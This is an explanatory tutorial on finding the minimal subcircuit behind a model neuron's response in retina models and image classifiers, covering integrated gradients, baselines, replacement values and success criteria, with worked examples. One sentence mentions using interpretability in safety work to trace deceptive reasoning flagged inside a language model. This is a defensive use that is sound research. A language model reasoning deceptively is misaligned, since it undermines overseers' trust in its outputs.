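# How to isolate the minimal subcircuit behind a neuron's firing in a neural network model

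## What it means to find the circuit behind one neuron's response

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output by passing numbers through many simple arithmetic elements called units. When one unit responds strongly to an image, thousands of others have usually been active too, but most of them had little effect on that response. Researchers in two fields have developed methods for finding the units that had a larger effect. Neuroscientists apply these methods to networks that imitate living nerve cells, hoping to learn how the cells work. In machine learning, this work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

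Neuroscientists first tried the approach on models of the retina, the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of interneurons to ganglion cells, whose fibres run to the brain. Physiologists already know a good deal about this wiring, so they can check an explanation drawn from a model against it.

### Units, weights and layers

A single unit does very little. It takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a threshold to the total:

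response = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. The threshold rule, called ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps a positive total and turns a negative one into zero. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative one inhibits it. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 2, their weights are +2 and −1, and the bias is −1. The response is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. Removing the first connection lowers the total to −3, so the response is zero.

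Thresholds make the effect of one unit depend on what the other units are doing at that moment, and this dependence causes most of the difficulty in this subject. Without thresholds, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum, and each part's contribution would be easy to read off.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The retina model that Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) analyzed in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* has two hidden layers and an output layer. Its input is a short film clip of 50 by 50 points over 40 time steps, or 100,000 numbers. The first layer is convolutional, meaning that it slides small blocks of weights across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. It has eight different blocks, each covering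 15 by 15 points and all 40 time steps. Each block fits into the image at 36 by 36 positions, so the layer has 8 × 36 × 36 = 10,368 units.

The units that share one block of weights form a channel. Each channel repeats one type of filter across the image, much as the retina repeats each type of cell across its surface. The second layer also has eight channels, and each of its units takes input from all eight channels of the first layer, with a separate 11-by-11 grid of weights for each. A grid that links one channel to another is called a kernel. The output layer has one model neuron for each ganglion cell in the recording. Each model neuron takes input from the entire second layer and outputs a firing rate, the expected number of electrical pulses (spikes) per unit of time.

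### Training a network to predict a recorded neuron

The network learns its weights from data. For *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) showed salamander retinas a 50-minute sequence of natural images and recorded the spikes of the ganglion cells. The image changed every second and jittered in between to imitate the small movements eyes make when they rest on something. The network starts with random weights, so its first predictions are poor. Gradient descent then repeatedly compares the predicted firing rates with the recorded ones and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

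*Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the model. Its error measure treats spikes as random events scattered around an average rate (a Poisson process). If the network predicts λ spikes in a short interval and the cell fires n, the penalty is λ − n log λ plus a constant, which is smallest when λ equals n. After training, a fair test of the model uses film it was not trained on.

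These networks do well on this test. A ganglion cell does not respond identically to the same film twice, which limits how accurately any model can predict its response, and both groups report accuracy close to that limit. McIntosh and colleagues also fitted the standard linear-nonlinear model, which applies a single filter to the stimulus and passes the result through a single nonlinear curve. The network did better with 25 minutes of recording than this simpler model did with 60, although it had 150,000 parameters to the simpler model's roughly 4,000 and might have been expected to need far more data.

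### Prediction without explanation

One advantage of the linear-nonlinear model is that a physiologist can see what it does by looking at its filter. Inspecting the deep network's 10,368 units and two further stages of weights reveals very little. Tanaka and colleagues worry that neuroscientists may have replaced one complex system, the biological circuit, with another, the deep network, and understood neither. A high score on held-out film does not remove that worry. It also leaves open whether the network gets its answers the way the retina does, since two quite different mechanisms can produce the same firing rates.

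Surya Ganguli, a Stanford neuroscientist who co-wrote all three retina papers, discussed this question with a general audience in his October 2024 talk *Can AI Match the Human Brain?* He calls the retina model a "digital twin", a network that predicts how the recorded cells would respond to new stimuli. He proposes building such twins and then explaining them. Given any stimulus that makes a neuron fire, the group's methods "carve out the essential subcircuit responsible for that firing", and the researchers then explain how that subcircuit works.

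The neuron in Ganguli's talk is a model neuron, and his word "essential" is looser than "minimal", the word used in the 2019 paper. He also said the group had done this for two decades' worth of retinal experiments, but Tanaka and colleagues did it for four kinds of stimulus, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe analysing "several" computations. The talk's main example is a cell that supposedly fires if and only if a moving object breaks Newton's first law by suddenly reversing. The cells in the 2019 paper do fire in a burst after a reversal, but they also respond to ordinary motion across their patch of the visual field.

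For some purposes, a twin that predicts a neuron's response may be enough without an explanation. Ganguli's essay *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026) describes how researchers used a twin of the visual cortex to find images that drove real neurons to high firing rates. The essay accepts that engineering can often do without human understanding as long as somebody can check the result, but holds that the purpose of basic science is insight. It borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's test that a person understands a physical system if they can say something about how its equations will turn out without solving them. For a network, that means knowing which parts matter for which aspects of its behaviour, at several levels of approximation. A subcircuit is one such approximation, valid for one response.

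### The task

A unit in a trained network, called the target unit, responds to a stimulus. The task is to find the subcircuit, which is the smallest part of the network that still produces that response when everything else is removed.

That sentence uses the ideas of sufficiency, necessity and minimality. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give simple definitions of the first two in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A part is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour occurs with only that part active, and necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. The whole network is always sufficient, so a subcircuit should also be minimal, meaning that removing any part of it would lose the response.

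A claim to have found "the" minimal subcircuit means little until the researcher states a standard of success, because different standards can give different subcircuits in the same network. For example, hidden units A, B and C might feed a target unit through weights of +1, with a bias of −1. If their activities are 2, 2 and 0.1, the target's response is 3.1. If the target only has to fire, A alone is enough (2 − 1 = 1), and so is B. Neither is necessary, so there are two minimal subcircuits with no hidden units in common. If the response has to stay within 5 per cent of the original, C can still be removed, but A and B must both stay.

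The subcircuit may need to include inhibitory units as well as the units that push the target's response up. McIntosh and colleagues found that their model neurons produced short, precisely timed bursts because positive and negative signals arrived in a particular order. Without its inhibitory units, a subcircuit might respond to the right stimulus but with the wrong timing.

Finding a subcircuit is different from finding the pixels that influenced a response. Many popular methods mark the regions of an image that most influenced an output, but Barez and colleagues note that such maps do not necessarily show how the network processed those regions. For example, when a model neuron fires because a bar on a blank screen has reversed direction, as in a physiology experiment, a map of important pixels can only highlight the bar, not show how the network detected the reversal.

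Finding the circuit behind one response is also different from finding what the target unit generally prefers. Researchers can find a unit's preferences by collecting the images that excite it most, or by computing an artificial image that drives it as hard as possible. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* studies real ganglion cells in the mouse this way, searching for the stimuli that excite them most. Its discussion distinguishes what a neuron encodes, how the circuit computes it, and why an animal might need it, and places the dissection of the retina model under "how".

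The difference between knowing what a neuron responds to and knowing how the network produces that response matters most for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. That list is accurate, but it doesn't identify which connections carried the signal when the neuron responded to one photograph of a car. Different images may activate the same neuron through different connections.

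### Two origins

In neuroscience, the idea took the form of model reduction, which means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that keeps the behaviour of interest. Tanaka and colleagues looked for the minimal subnetwork behind the model's response to each of several well-studied stimuli. They chose responses that the classical description of a visual neuron, a fixed template laid over the stimulus, cannot reproduce. They computed how much each first-layer unit contributed to the response, pooled the units that a simple stimulus affects in the same way, and built a much smaller network from the large contributors. For one of the responses, three of the eight channels were enough. They define the final set as the smallest that captures "the defining features of the phenomena of interest", so the researcher has to decide what those features are.

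The other line of work began with image classifiers and used no neural recordings. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and defined a circuit as a set of features (usually single units) together with the weights that connect them. They often worked with fewer than a dozen features at a time and read the weights directly. For example, one curve-detecting unit takes input from a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, where the positive weights lie along a curve. Earlier detectors tuned to the opposite orientation inhibit the unit.

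This was slow to do by hand. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) also objected that explaining a car detector by its connections to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies leaves open what justifies ignoring the other connections, and how much of the detector's original behaviour remains without them. They selected connections automatically and measured how much of the behaviour was lost. For one unit type in the classifier AlexNet, they cut 12,864 kernels down to 13 and still got closely matching responses.

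Hamblin and colleagues also distinguished feature circuits from subcircuits, a distinction the retina work had left implicit. A feature circuit preserves the target unit's responses across a broad sample of images, while a subcircuit accounts for its response to one or a few images and can be even smaller. According to Barez and colleagues, research on language models has since divided similarly between circuits for a general capability and circuits for the answer to a single query.

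### What a subcircuit is for

Neuroscientists want a subcircuit because it gives them a hypothesis to test in a living retina. If three channels of the retina model account for a response, and those channels resemble known types of interneuron, then blocking the corresponding cells should abolish or distort the response. Physiologists can already block some of these cells with drugs. They can use the model to choose which cells to block and predict the effect, for responses that nobody had explained satisfactorily before. The hypothesis may be wrong even when the subcircuit reproduces the model perfectly, because the retina may produce the response by a different mechanism.

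People who study classifiers and language models want to know why a particular network gave a particular response, and they can test an explanation on the network itself rather than against biological tissue. Olah and colleagues work with small circuits for this reason, arguing that someone who understands one should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Barez and colleagues see a use in safety work, where a detector may flag deceptive reasoning inside a language model and someone must then find out whether the alarm was false and, if not, what produced the deception. They also warn that an analysis can find a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and that locating a mechanism does not by itself give reliable control over it.

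## Choosing the response, the stimulus, the parts and the standard of success

Before computing anything, a researcher has to decide what counts as the response, which stimulus to use and what to compare it with, how finely to divide the network, what to replace the removed parts with, and how good the result has to be. Each of these choices can change which parts end up in the subcircuit, so two groups can study the same network and get different answers without either making a mistake.

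### The response

Most of the methods explain a single number. For a retina model, the simplest choice is the firing rate in one time bin. Tanaka and colleagues write it as r(t) = F[s(t)], where s(t) is the film clip and F is the whole network.

But a burst lasts several bins, and different parts may drive its beginning and its end. Tanaka and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for every bin and plotted each channel's contribution over time. They also describe summing each channel's contributions over a window, which gives one total for the whole burst. These totals make the parts easy to rank, but a channel that excites the cell early in the burst and inhibits it later may have a total near zero even though it sets the burst's timing.

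In an image classifier, the target is often a whole channel, which produces a map with one value for each position in the image. Hamblin and colleagues reduced this map to a single number in two ways. For feature circuits, they summed the absolute values across the map, which counted every response, including weak and negative ones. For subcircuits, they took only the highest value, which belongs to one position and so to one patch of the image. This makes it the better choice for explaining why a unit fired.

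The target can be a weighted sum of the activities of all the units in a layer, with a fixed set of weights called a direction. A single unit is the special case in which its own weight is 1 and the others are 0. A direction lets researchers study something that the network represents across many units, but they must first find the direction and justify it. Neuroscientists who model a recorded cell can skip this step because the model neuron is already what they want to explain.

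It also matters whether the response is measured before or after the target's threshold. After a ReLU, slightly inhibited and strongly inhibited units both output zero. Hamblin and colleagues studied a unit in AlexNet that responds to concentric circles and found that right-angled corners gave it negative values. They could then extract subcircuits for the inhibition, which would have been impossible using only positive responses.

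### The stimulus

Using a single image makes the question most specific and usually gives the smallest subcircuit. Using a set of images makes the result less dependent on the quirks of one picture, but only if the network handles all of them in the same way. When Hamblin and colleagues tested their circle-detecting unit on short arcs at two rotations, the two subcircuits shared less than 10 per cent of their kernels. A set that mixed the two arcs would have produced one larger subcircuit containing both mechanisms. However, a subcircuit extracted from one arc also preserved the unit's responses to larger and smaller arcs at the same rotation, so one image can sometimes represent a group of similar images.

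Neuroscientists often use the flashes and moving bars of classic experiments, which lets them compare the results with decades of recordings. Simple stimuli also make the calculation much smaller. When the whole screen has the same brightness, all 1,296 units in a first-layer channel of the retina model have the same filtered input, so Tanaka and colleagues could add their contributions and work with eight numbers instead of 10,368. Natural films lack this symmetry, so they suggested compressing the activity statistically for such films, but left this for later work.

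The retina model was not trained on laboratory stimuli, so it might respond to them through a mechanism that natural film never engages. Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked this by comparing the patterns of contributions from the first-layer channels. The patterns behind several laboratory responses lay within the range that natural scenes produced, which eases this concern for those responses. But the model initially failed to distinguish an object moving against its background from movement of the whole scene, and could do so only after the group trained it on films of swimming fish. Looking for the subcircuit behind a response makes sense only if the network has learned to give that response.

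The stimulus can also be a most exciting input, the artificial image that produces the strongest response in a model neuron. To find it, the computer starts with random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the predicted response, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase that response, and repeats this many times while limiting the contrast.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested such images in living mice. They showed the mice 5,100 natural images while recording from neurons in the primary visual cortex. Overnight they trained digital twins and used them to compute each neuron's most exciting input, along with 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while still producing at least 85 per cent of the twin's maximum response. The next day they showed the new images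 to the mice and recorded from the same neurons. In the 500 neurons tested, the 20 images produced an average of 75 per cent of the response to the most exciting input. That is close to the prediction, although the group had chosen neurons whose 20 images were especially varied.

One neuron can respond strongly to many quite different images. Many of the neurons responded to a fixed pattern in one part of their patch of the visual field and to almost any piece of a certain texture in the other part. A subcircuit extracted from one optimised image may not explain the response to another, so it is worth running the method on several.

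Optimised images are also unusual. When Ding and colleagues used the twin to search more than 41 million pieces of natural photographs, only 0.006 per cent reached the 85 per cent level. A most exciting input is a poor guide to what a circuit usually does, though it is a good choice for finding out what the circuit can do at its limit.

The search settings also affect which stimulus is found. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes a search for short films that maximised the average response of mouse ganglion cells over 0.66 seconds. Some of the films flickered rapidly, because a cell that responds only briefly needs repeated stimulation to keep its average response high. The flicker disappeared with a shorter window. Cells that respond to both brightening and dimming had two different optimal stimuli, and the starting noise influenced which one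 the search found.

Another option is to search a large collection of photographs for the ones that drive the model neuron hardest. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, ran 1.2 million photographs through digital twins of neurons in two visual areas of the macaque, V1 and V4. For each neuron they kept the 15 photographs with the strongest predicted response and the 15 with the weakest. A language model then described what each set had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the description. In V4, these pictures drove 96.1 per cent of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10 per cent for random photographs. The strongest images for a neuron therefore usually share something a person could put into words, so they are a sensible starting set. The weakest images can be used the same way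 to study inhibition.

The responses to the new pictures came from the twins, not from monkeys. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, which also uses twins to find the images that drive a neuron most and least, lists this as its main limitation. As safeguards, the study used only neurons whose responses the twin predicted well and checked the chosen images on other models. Anyone using an optimised stimulus to find a subcircuit can do the same.

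### The baseline

A contribution is always relative to a baseline. Integrated gradients, the attribution method in the retina studies, adds up the target's sensitivity along a path from the baseline stimulus to the actual one. The contributions sum to the response to the actual stimulus minus the response to the baseline.

Suppose hidden units A and B each reach an activity of 2 and feed a target through weights of +1, with a bias of −1, so that the response is 3. If both units are silent at the baseline and rise together, each gets a contribution of 1.5. If B is already at 2 at the baseline, the target's response there is 1, which leaves a difference of 2 to explain, and A gets all of it. Changing only the baseline has reduced B's share of the explanation from half to zero.

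The usual baseline for the retina is a grey screen at average brightness. Physiologists often show one between stimuli, so real cells encounter it too. Tanaka and colleagues assume that the model neuron does not respond to the grey screen, in which case the contributions add up to its whole firing rate. For a neuron that does respond, they add up only to the change from its firing rate at the grey screen.

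*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compares alternative baselines for image classifiers. With an all-black baseline, black pixels get no credit, even when they make up the object the network recognised. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. The article also gives a medical example. If a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, a baseline of zero would give no importance to a reading of zero, even though such a reading would be fatal.

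Using a blurred copy of the image avoids the need to choose a colour. Blurring keeps broad areas of light and dark but removes fine detail, so the contributions go mainly to pixels that differ from their neighbours. This may suit a classifier that recognises objects by their edges. It would be useless for a flash that fills the whole screen, because blurring a uniform screen changes nothing and every contribution would be zero.

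If the baseline is the mean of the training images, the contributions explain why the target responded differently than it would to an average picture. But the mean of thousands of photographs is a blur that the network has probably never received as input. The article describes a better version, which computes the contributions against many individual training images and averages the results. This takes more computation but avoids favouring one colour. The contributions then explain the difference from the target's typical response rather than from its response to a blank screen.

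Tanaka and colleagues illustrate how much the baseline matters. Some ganglion cells fire a large burst when one flash is missing from a regular series. With a blank screen as the baseline, the missing flash gets no credit for the burst because it is also blank. When they used an uninterrupted series of flashes as the baseline, the contributions concentrated at the moment of the first missing flash. The blank baseline is suitable for finding which earlier flashes produced the burst, and the uninterrupted series for finding why the cell responded to the missing one.

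The 2020 article does not find a best baseline and expresses doubt that the available tests could identify one. In practice, the baseline should differ from the stimulus only in the respect that needs explaining.

### The size of the parts

Treating each channel as one part gives the smallest search. The retina model's first layer has eight channels, so a computer could try all 2⁸ = 256 possible selections. Treating the layer's 10,368 units separately would give 2¹⁰³⁶⁸ selections, too many for any computer to try. Channels also suit the biological question because they correspond to types of cell.

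Treating each channel as one part loses information about where things happen. Position doesn't matter for a flash that fills the screen, but it does for a moving bar, so for bars Tanaka and colleagues kept the 36 positions along the direction of movement, which gave 8 × 36 = 288 parts. Counting large parts can also make a subcircuit seem smaller than it is. For example, a subcircuit of three first-layer channels contains 3,888 units.

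Kernels are a good unit to remove when the goal is a readable diagram, because each kernel is one arrow in a diagram of channels. Engineers who prune networks to make them faster usually remove whole filters, meaning all the kernels that feed one channel. Hamblin and colleagues removed individual kernels instead, which also let them cut the connection from one channel to another while leaving both in place. The same method can remove individual weights, but if every kernel loses only half its weights, the diagram is no easier to read because every arrow remains.

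Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, let the user choose the size of the parts. In their experiments, they used single units for a network that classifies handwritten digits and whole filters for networks that classify camera images. These choices were a compromise between keeping the search manageable and keeping the result readable. In language models, where single units often respond to several unrelated things, researchers may instead use sparse features, which a second network learns from the language model's activity.

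"Smallest" only makes sense once the parts are fixed. The selection with the fewest channels may not have the fewest kernels, since two sparsely connected channels can have fewer kernels in total than one densely connected channel.

### What replaces a removed part

A researcher who removes a unit from a trained network still has to supply a value in its place, because later units take its output as input. The most common choice is zero. Hamblin and colleagues set the weights of each removed kernel to zero and did not retrain the rest. Retraining might have improved the match, but it would have changed what the remaining weights compute, so the result would no longer be a part of the original network.

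Zero can be far outside a unit's normal range. Suppose unit B stays between 4 and 6 whatever the stimulus, and the target has a bias of −5 that cancels it out. Unit A responds to the stimulus with an activity of 3. Both weights are +1, so when B is at 5 the response is 3 + 5 − 5 = 3. Setting B to zero gives a total of −2 and the target stops firing, so B looks essential. Setting B to its mean of 5 leaves the response unchanged, which suggests that B is irrelevant. The second result is more useful here, because B supplies a constant and has almost nothing to do with the stimulus.

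Hadad and colleagues describe the general objection to setting a unit to zero, which is that if the unit was never at zero during training, the network has not learned to handle that value and its behaviour may be meaningless. The objection is weaker for a unit that is silent on most images, because zero is its normal state.

The mean has a similar weakness. A unit that is always either at 0 or at 10 may have a mean of 5, a value it never takes. Using the unit's activity from another stimulus avoids this, because the unit did take that value, although perhaps never in combination with the rest of the current activity. The choice of the other stimulus then affects which units stay in the subcircuit. If the response of interest is a burst after a moving bar reverses, the values could come from a bar that keeps going. Units that respond equally to both bars would drop out, leaving only the ones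 that matter for the reversal. With values from a blank screen, units that respond to any bar would stay in.

Hadad and colleagues ran the same search on four image networks, replacing the removed parts with zeros in one version and with means in the other. The circuits were nearly the same size, averaging 65.1 filters with zeros and 64.1 with means in one network, and 20.0 and 19.2 units in another. Similar size does not show that the circuits contained the same parts, and many of the circuits stopped matching the full network when the replacement values varied.

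Giving each removed unit its baseline value, such as its activity on a grey screen, keeps the removal consistent with the scoring, but it can also make the method look better than it is. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports a test that removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. Scores from a blurred baseline did particularly well when removing a pixel also meant blurring it. A second test with a different replacement value is a useful check.

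### The standard of success

The strictest common standard limits how far a circuit's output may differ from the full network's. Hadad and colleagues count a circuit as faithful if this difference is no more than a fixed amount, δ. Hamblin and colleagues used a similar measure for subcircuits, dividing the difference between the original response and the subcircuit's by the mean original response. When they compared the parts of two subcircuits, they used versions that kept this figure below 0.15.

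For feature circuits, they instead measured the correlation between the two sets of responses across 2,000 images. Correlation is more forgiving, since a circuit that gives exactly half the original response to every image still has a perfect correlation of 1. That is fine for finding out what a unit is selective for, but not for explaining its firing rate. Correlation also requires a varied set of images and is undefined for a single image.

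The weakest standard is that the target still fires. Intermediate standards describe a qualitative signature. For the burst after a missing flash, Tanaka and colleagues required that it be large and that it peak later when the flashes were further apart. Checking this takes several series of flashes with different spacing, because the signature is a relation between responses.

A small example with inhibition and timing shows what each standard would keep. A target unit with a bias of −1 takes input from three hidden units over four time steps. The excitatory unit E has a weight of +1 and activities of 2, 6, 6 and 2. The steady unit S is also excitatory, with a weight of +1 and a constant activity of 1. The inhibitory unit I has a weight of −1 and activities of 0, 0, 5 and 2. The target's response is 2, 6, 1, 0, a short burst that peaks at the second step. The results below replace the activities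 of removed units with zeros.

| Standard | Smallest subcircuit | Response of the subcircuit |
|---|---|---|
| The target fires at some point | E | 1, 5, 5, 1 |
| The response at step 2 is within 10 per cent | E and S | 2, 6, 6, 2 |
| The response peaks at step 2 and falls below half its peak by step 3 | E and I | 1, 5, 0, 0 |
| The response is within 0.5 at every step | E, S and I | 2, 6, 1, 0 |

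Someone who looked only at the peak would conclude that inhibition plays no part in this response, while someone interested in the timing of the burst would keep the inhibitory unit and discard the steady one. The result also depends on the replacement value. S is always at 1, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing. E and I would then reproduce the full response exactly, so S would not be needed under any of the four standards.

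A tighter tolerance is not always better. The twins that Ding and colleagues trained had a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses to new images. A subcircuit that matches such a twin to within 1 per cent is hardly a better guide to the real neuron than one that matches it to within 5 per cent, and it may need many more parts. The twin's imperfect match to the recordings does not limit claims about the network alone. A qualitative signature often gives the smallest and most readable subcircuit, but it is the easiest standard to adjust after seeing the result, so it should be defined precisely enough for someone else to apply.

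### What to write down before starting

- The target unit, whether its value comes from before or after the threshold, and the time bins or map position that count as the response.
- The stimulus or set of stimuli, the reason for grouping them together, and whether the network's training included anything similar.
- The baseline, and the target's response to it.
- The type of part, and how many of them the network has.
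- The value that will replace a removed part, and a second value for checking the result.
- The standard of success, with its tolerance or an exact description of the signature.

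## Scoring how much each hidden unit contributed

Once the target unit, the stimulus and the baseline are settled, the next step is to score how much each hidden unit contributed to the response, and in which direction. A unit's activity or outgoing weights alone can't provide this score, because a very active unit may have almost no influence on the target, and a threshold further along may block the signal from a unit with large outgoing weights.

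*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to score pixels. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extended the method to hidden units and called the result conductance. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the same quantity the interneuron contribution when the unit is an interneuron in a model of the retina.

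### Small steps from baseline to stimulus

The calculation uses a series of stimuli that leads gradually from the baseline to the actual stimulus. If s′ is the baseline and s is the stimulus, the series is

s(α) = s′ + α(s − s′), with α rising from 0 to 1.

The path is straight because every pixel completes the same fraction of its total change at each step. The retina model receives each pixel as a difference from average brightness, so a grey screen is all zeros and s(α) is αs. Along the path, the film clip stays the same while its contrast rises steadily.

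Now suppose α rises by a tiny amount. Each hidden unit in the first layer changes its activity slightly, and the response changes as a result. By the chain rule of calculus, the change in the response is a sum with one term for each unit in the layer. Each term multiplies the change in that unit's activity by the sensitivity of the response to it, which is how fast the response would change if only that unit's activity rose. A computer can find all these sensitivities at once by working backwards through the network, as it does during training. Adding up the steps gives

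F(s) − F(s′) = Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂zⱼ)(dzⱼ/dα) dα = Σⱼ Aⱼ

Here F is the response, zⱼ is the activity of unit j, ∂F/∂zⱼ is the sensitivity, and Aⱼ is the unit's attribution. The sum is exact no matter how many thresholds the network contains, because the calculation assigns every small change in the response to some unit. The sum covers every unit in one layer. The scores in the next layer also account for the whole response, so adding scores from both layers would count it twice.

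The formula becomes simpler in the first layer. Before its threshold, a first-layer unit holds a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias, zⱼ = wⱼ·s + bⱼ. As the contrast rises from a grey screen, this value changes at a constant rate of wⱼ·s. The bias drops out because it does not change. The constant can come outside the integral, which leaves

Aⱼ = (wⱼ·s) × Gⱼ, where Gⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂zⱼ) dα

The term wⱼ·s is the activity that the stimulus produces in the unit. Gⱼ is the effective weight, the average sensitivity along the path, which combines all the routes from the unit to the target into one number. An attribution is positive when the stimulus excites a unit with a positive effective weight, or when it suppresses a unit with a negative one, which amounts to releasing the target from inhibition. A physiologist would look for different cells in these two cases, so it helps to keep both factors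 as well as their product.

A model neuron is only approximately silent at the grey screen, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues use a smoothed threshold (softplus) for the output, which never reaches exactly zero. A penalty on activity during training helps keep the baseline rate near zero, so the error from assuming silence should be small.

### A network with three hidden units

A small network makes the calculation easier to follow. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, three hidden units and one target:

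h₁ = x₁  
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)  
h₃ = x₁  
y = ReLU(3h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.1h₃ − 1)

Unit h₁ excites the target strongly, h₃ excites it weakly, and h₂ inhibits it. At baseline, both inputs are 0, so the target's total is −1 and its response is 0. The stimulus raises both inputs to 1. Units h₁, h₂ and h₃ then reach 1, 0.5 and 1, and the target's response is 3 − 1 + 0.1 − 1 = 1.1.

Along the straight path, both inputs equal α. At first the target's total is 3.1α − 1, which stays negative until α reaches about 0.32. The target is silent up to that point, so its sensitivity to every hidden unit is zero. Between 0.32 and 0.5 the target responds while h₂ is below its threshold. From 0.5 onwards h₂ is also active and makes the response rise more slowly.

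The target's sensitivity to h₁ is therefore 0 for the first 32 per cent of the path and 3 for the remaining 68 per cent, an average of 2.03. Since h₁ rises by 1, its attribution is 2.03. The same calculation with a weight of 0.1 gives h₃ an attribution of 0.07. Unit h₂ rises by 0.5, entirely while the target is active, so its attribution is −2 × 0.5 = −1.00. The three attributions add up to 1.10.

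Calculating the effective weights requires each unit's activity before its threshold is applied. This activity rises by 1 for all three units, giving effective weights of 2.03, −1.00 and 0.07, compared with actual weights of 3, −2 and 0.1. The effective weight of h₂ is half its actual weight because h₂ is silent for half the path.

Effective weights depend on the stimulus, so a circuit diagram labelled with them is valid only for the stimulus that produced them. If both inputs rise to 2 instead of 1, the target and h₂ are above their thresholds for more of the path, and the effective weights become 2.52, −1.50 and 0.08.

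A computer approximates the integral using a finite number of steps. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) multiply the sensitivity at each step by the unit's change since the previous step, then add up the products. With ten steps, the three scores in the example sum to 1.17, and with a hundred they sum to 1.108. Comparing the scores' sum with the true difference in the response is an easy way to check whether there are enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues say the method usually takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

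Multiplying a unit's total change by the target's average sensitivity to it works when the unit changes at a constant rate, but h₂ does not if its activity is measured after its threshold. The target's average sensitivity to h₂ over the whole path is about −1.35, which would give an attribution of −0.68 and a total of 1.42. These values are wrong because the average includes the early part of the path, when the target was silent and h₂ had not begun to rise.

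A popular method for language models still uses this kind of product. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a fast estimate of the effect of replacing a component's activity with its activity on another input. The method averages the sensitivity along a path because the sensitivity at a single point underestimates a component's effect where the function is flat, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains. The shortcut is less of a problem for this method because estimating replacement effects does not require an exact sum.

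### Simpler scores

In the same network, integrated gradients differs from two simpler scores. Gradient times activation multiplies each unit's activity at the stimulus by the target's sensitivity to that unit at that one point. Single-unit ablation sets one unit to zero and measures how far the target's response drops.

| Unit | Integrated gradients | Gradient times activation | Drop in response when removed |
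|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2.03 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| h₂ | −1.00 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| h₃ | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.10 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Gradient times activation overshoots the response by 1.0, which is the drive needed to overcome the target's bias of −1. It can also miss a contribution entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x going from 0 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 but is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at the stimulus, x = 2, is zero and x receives a score of zero. A real circuit could work like this if the target received a steady drive and the input only switched off a unit that inhibited it, because more input would have no effect once that unit was silent.

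Ablation directly measures how the target's response changes, but only when one unit is removed and everything else stays in place. Removing h₁ silences the target, removing h₂ raises the response to 2.1, and removing h₃ lowers it to 1.0. These effects do not add up to the response, and ablation overlooks units that can substitute for each other. Suppose two hidden units, a and b, both reach 1 and the target's response is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). The response is 1 and stays at 1 if either unit is removed, so ablation scores both units zero, as does gradient times activation. Integrated gradients gives each 0.5 because both raise the response during the first half of the path.

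Neuroscientists usually summarise a visual cell with a fixed filter called its linear receptive field. Tanaka and colleagues treat this filter as the response's sensitivity to each pixel when the screen is blank. Multiplying the filter by the stimulus predicts the response well only when the stimulus is weak. In the three-unit network, this method predicts no response to any stimulus, because the target is below its threshold at the baseline. Physiologists usually estimate the filter from responses to random flicker, which avoids this extreme failure but still produces one filter for all stimuli. Integrated gradients in effect uses a different filter for each stimulus, chosen so that the contributions add up to the response's actual change from the baseline.

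Dhamdhere and colleagues compared such scores on an Inception image classifier. For each of 100 photographs, they removed the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and checked how well the scores correlated with the effect of removal. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for the average sensitivity along the path (which leaves out the unit's activity), and 0.07 for activity alone. They point out that removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient, so this test favours gradient times activation.

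Conductance did better than gradient times activation at choosing a few filters for simple classifiers trained to tell five kinds of object apart. With five filters, accuracy averaged over four such tasks was 69 per cent for conductance and 57 per cent for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the scores were closer, at 88 and 84 per cent. The test measures how well a filter distinguishes whole classes of image, which is quite different from explaining a single response.

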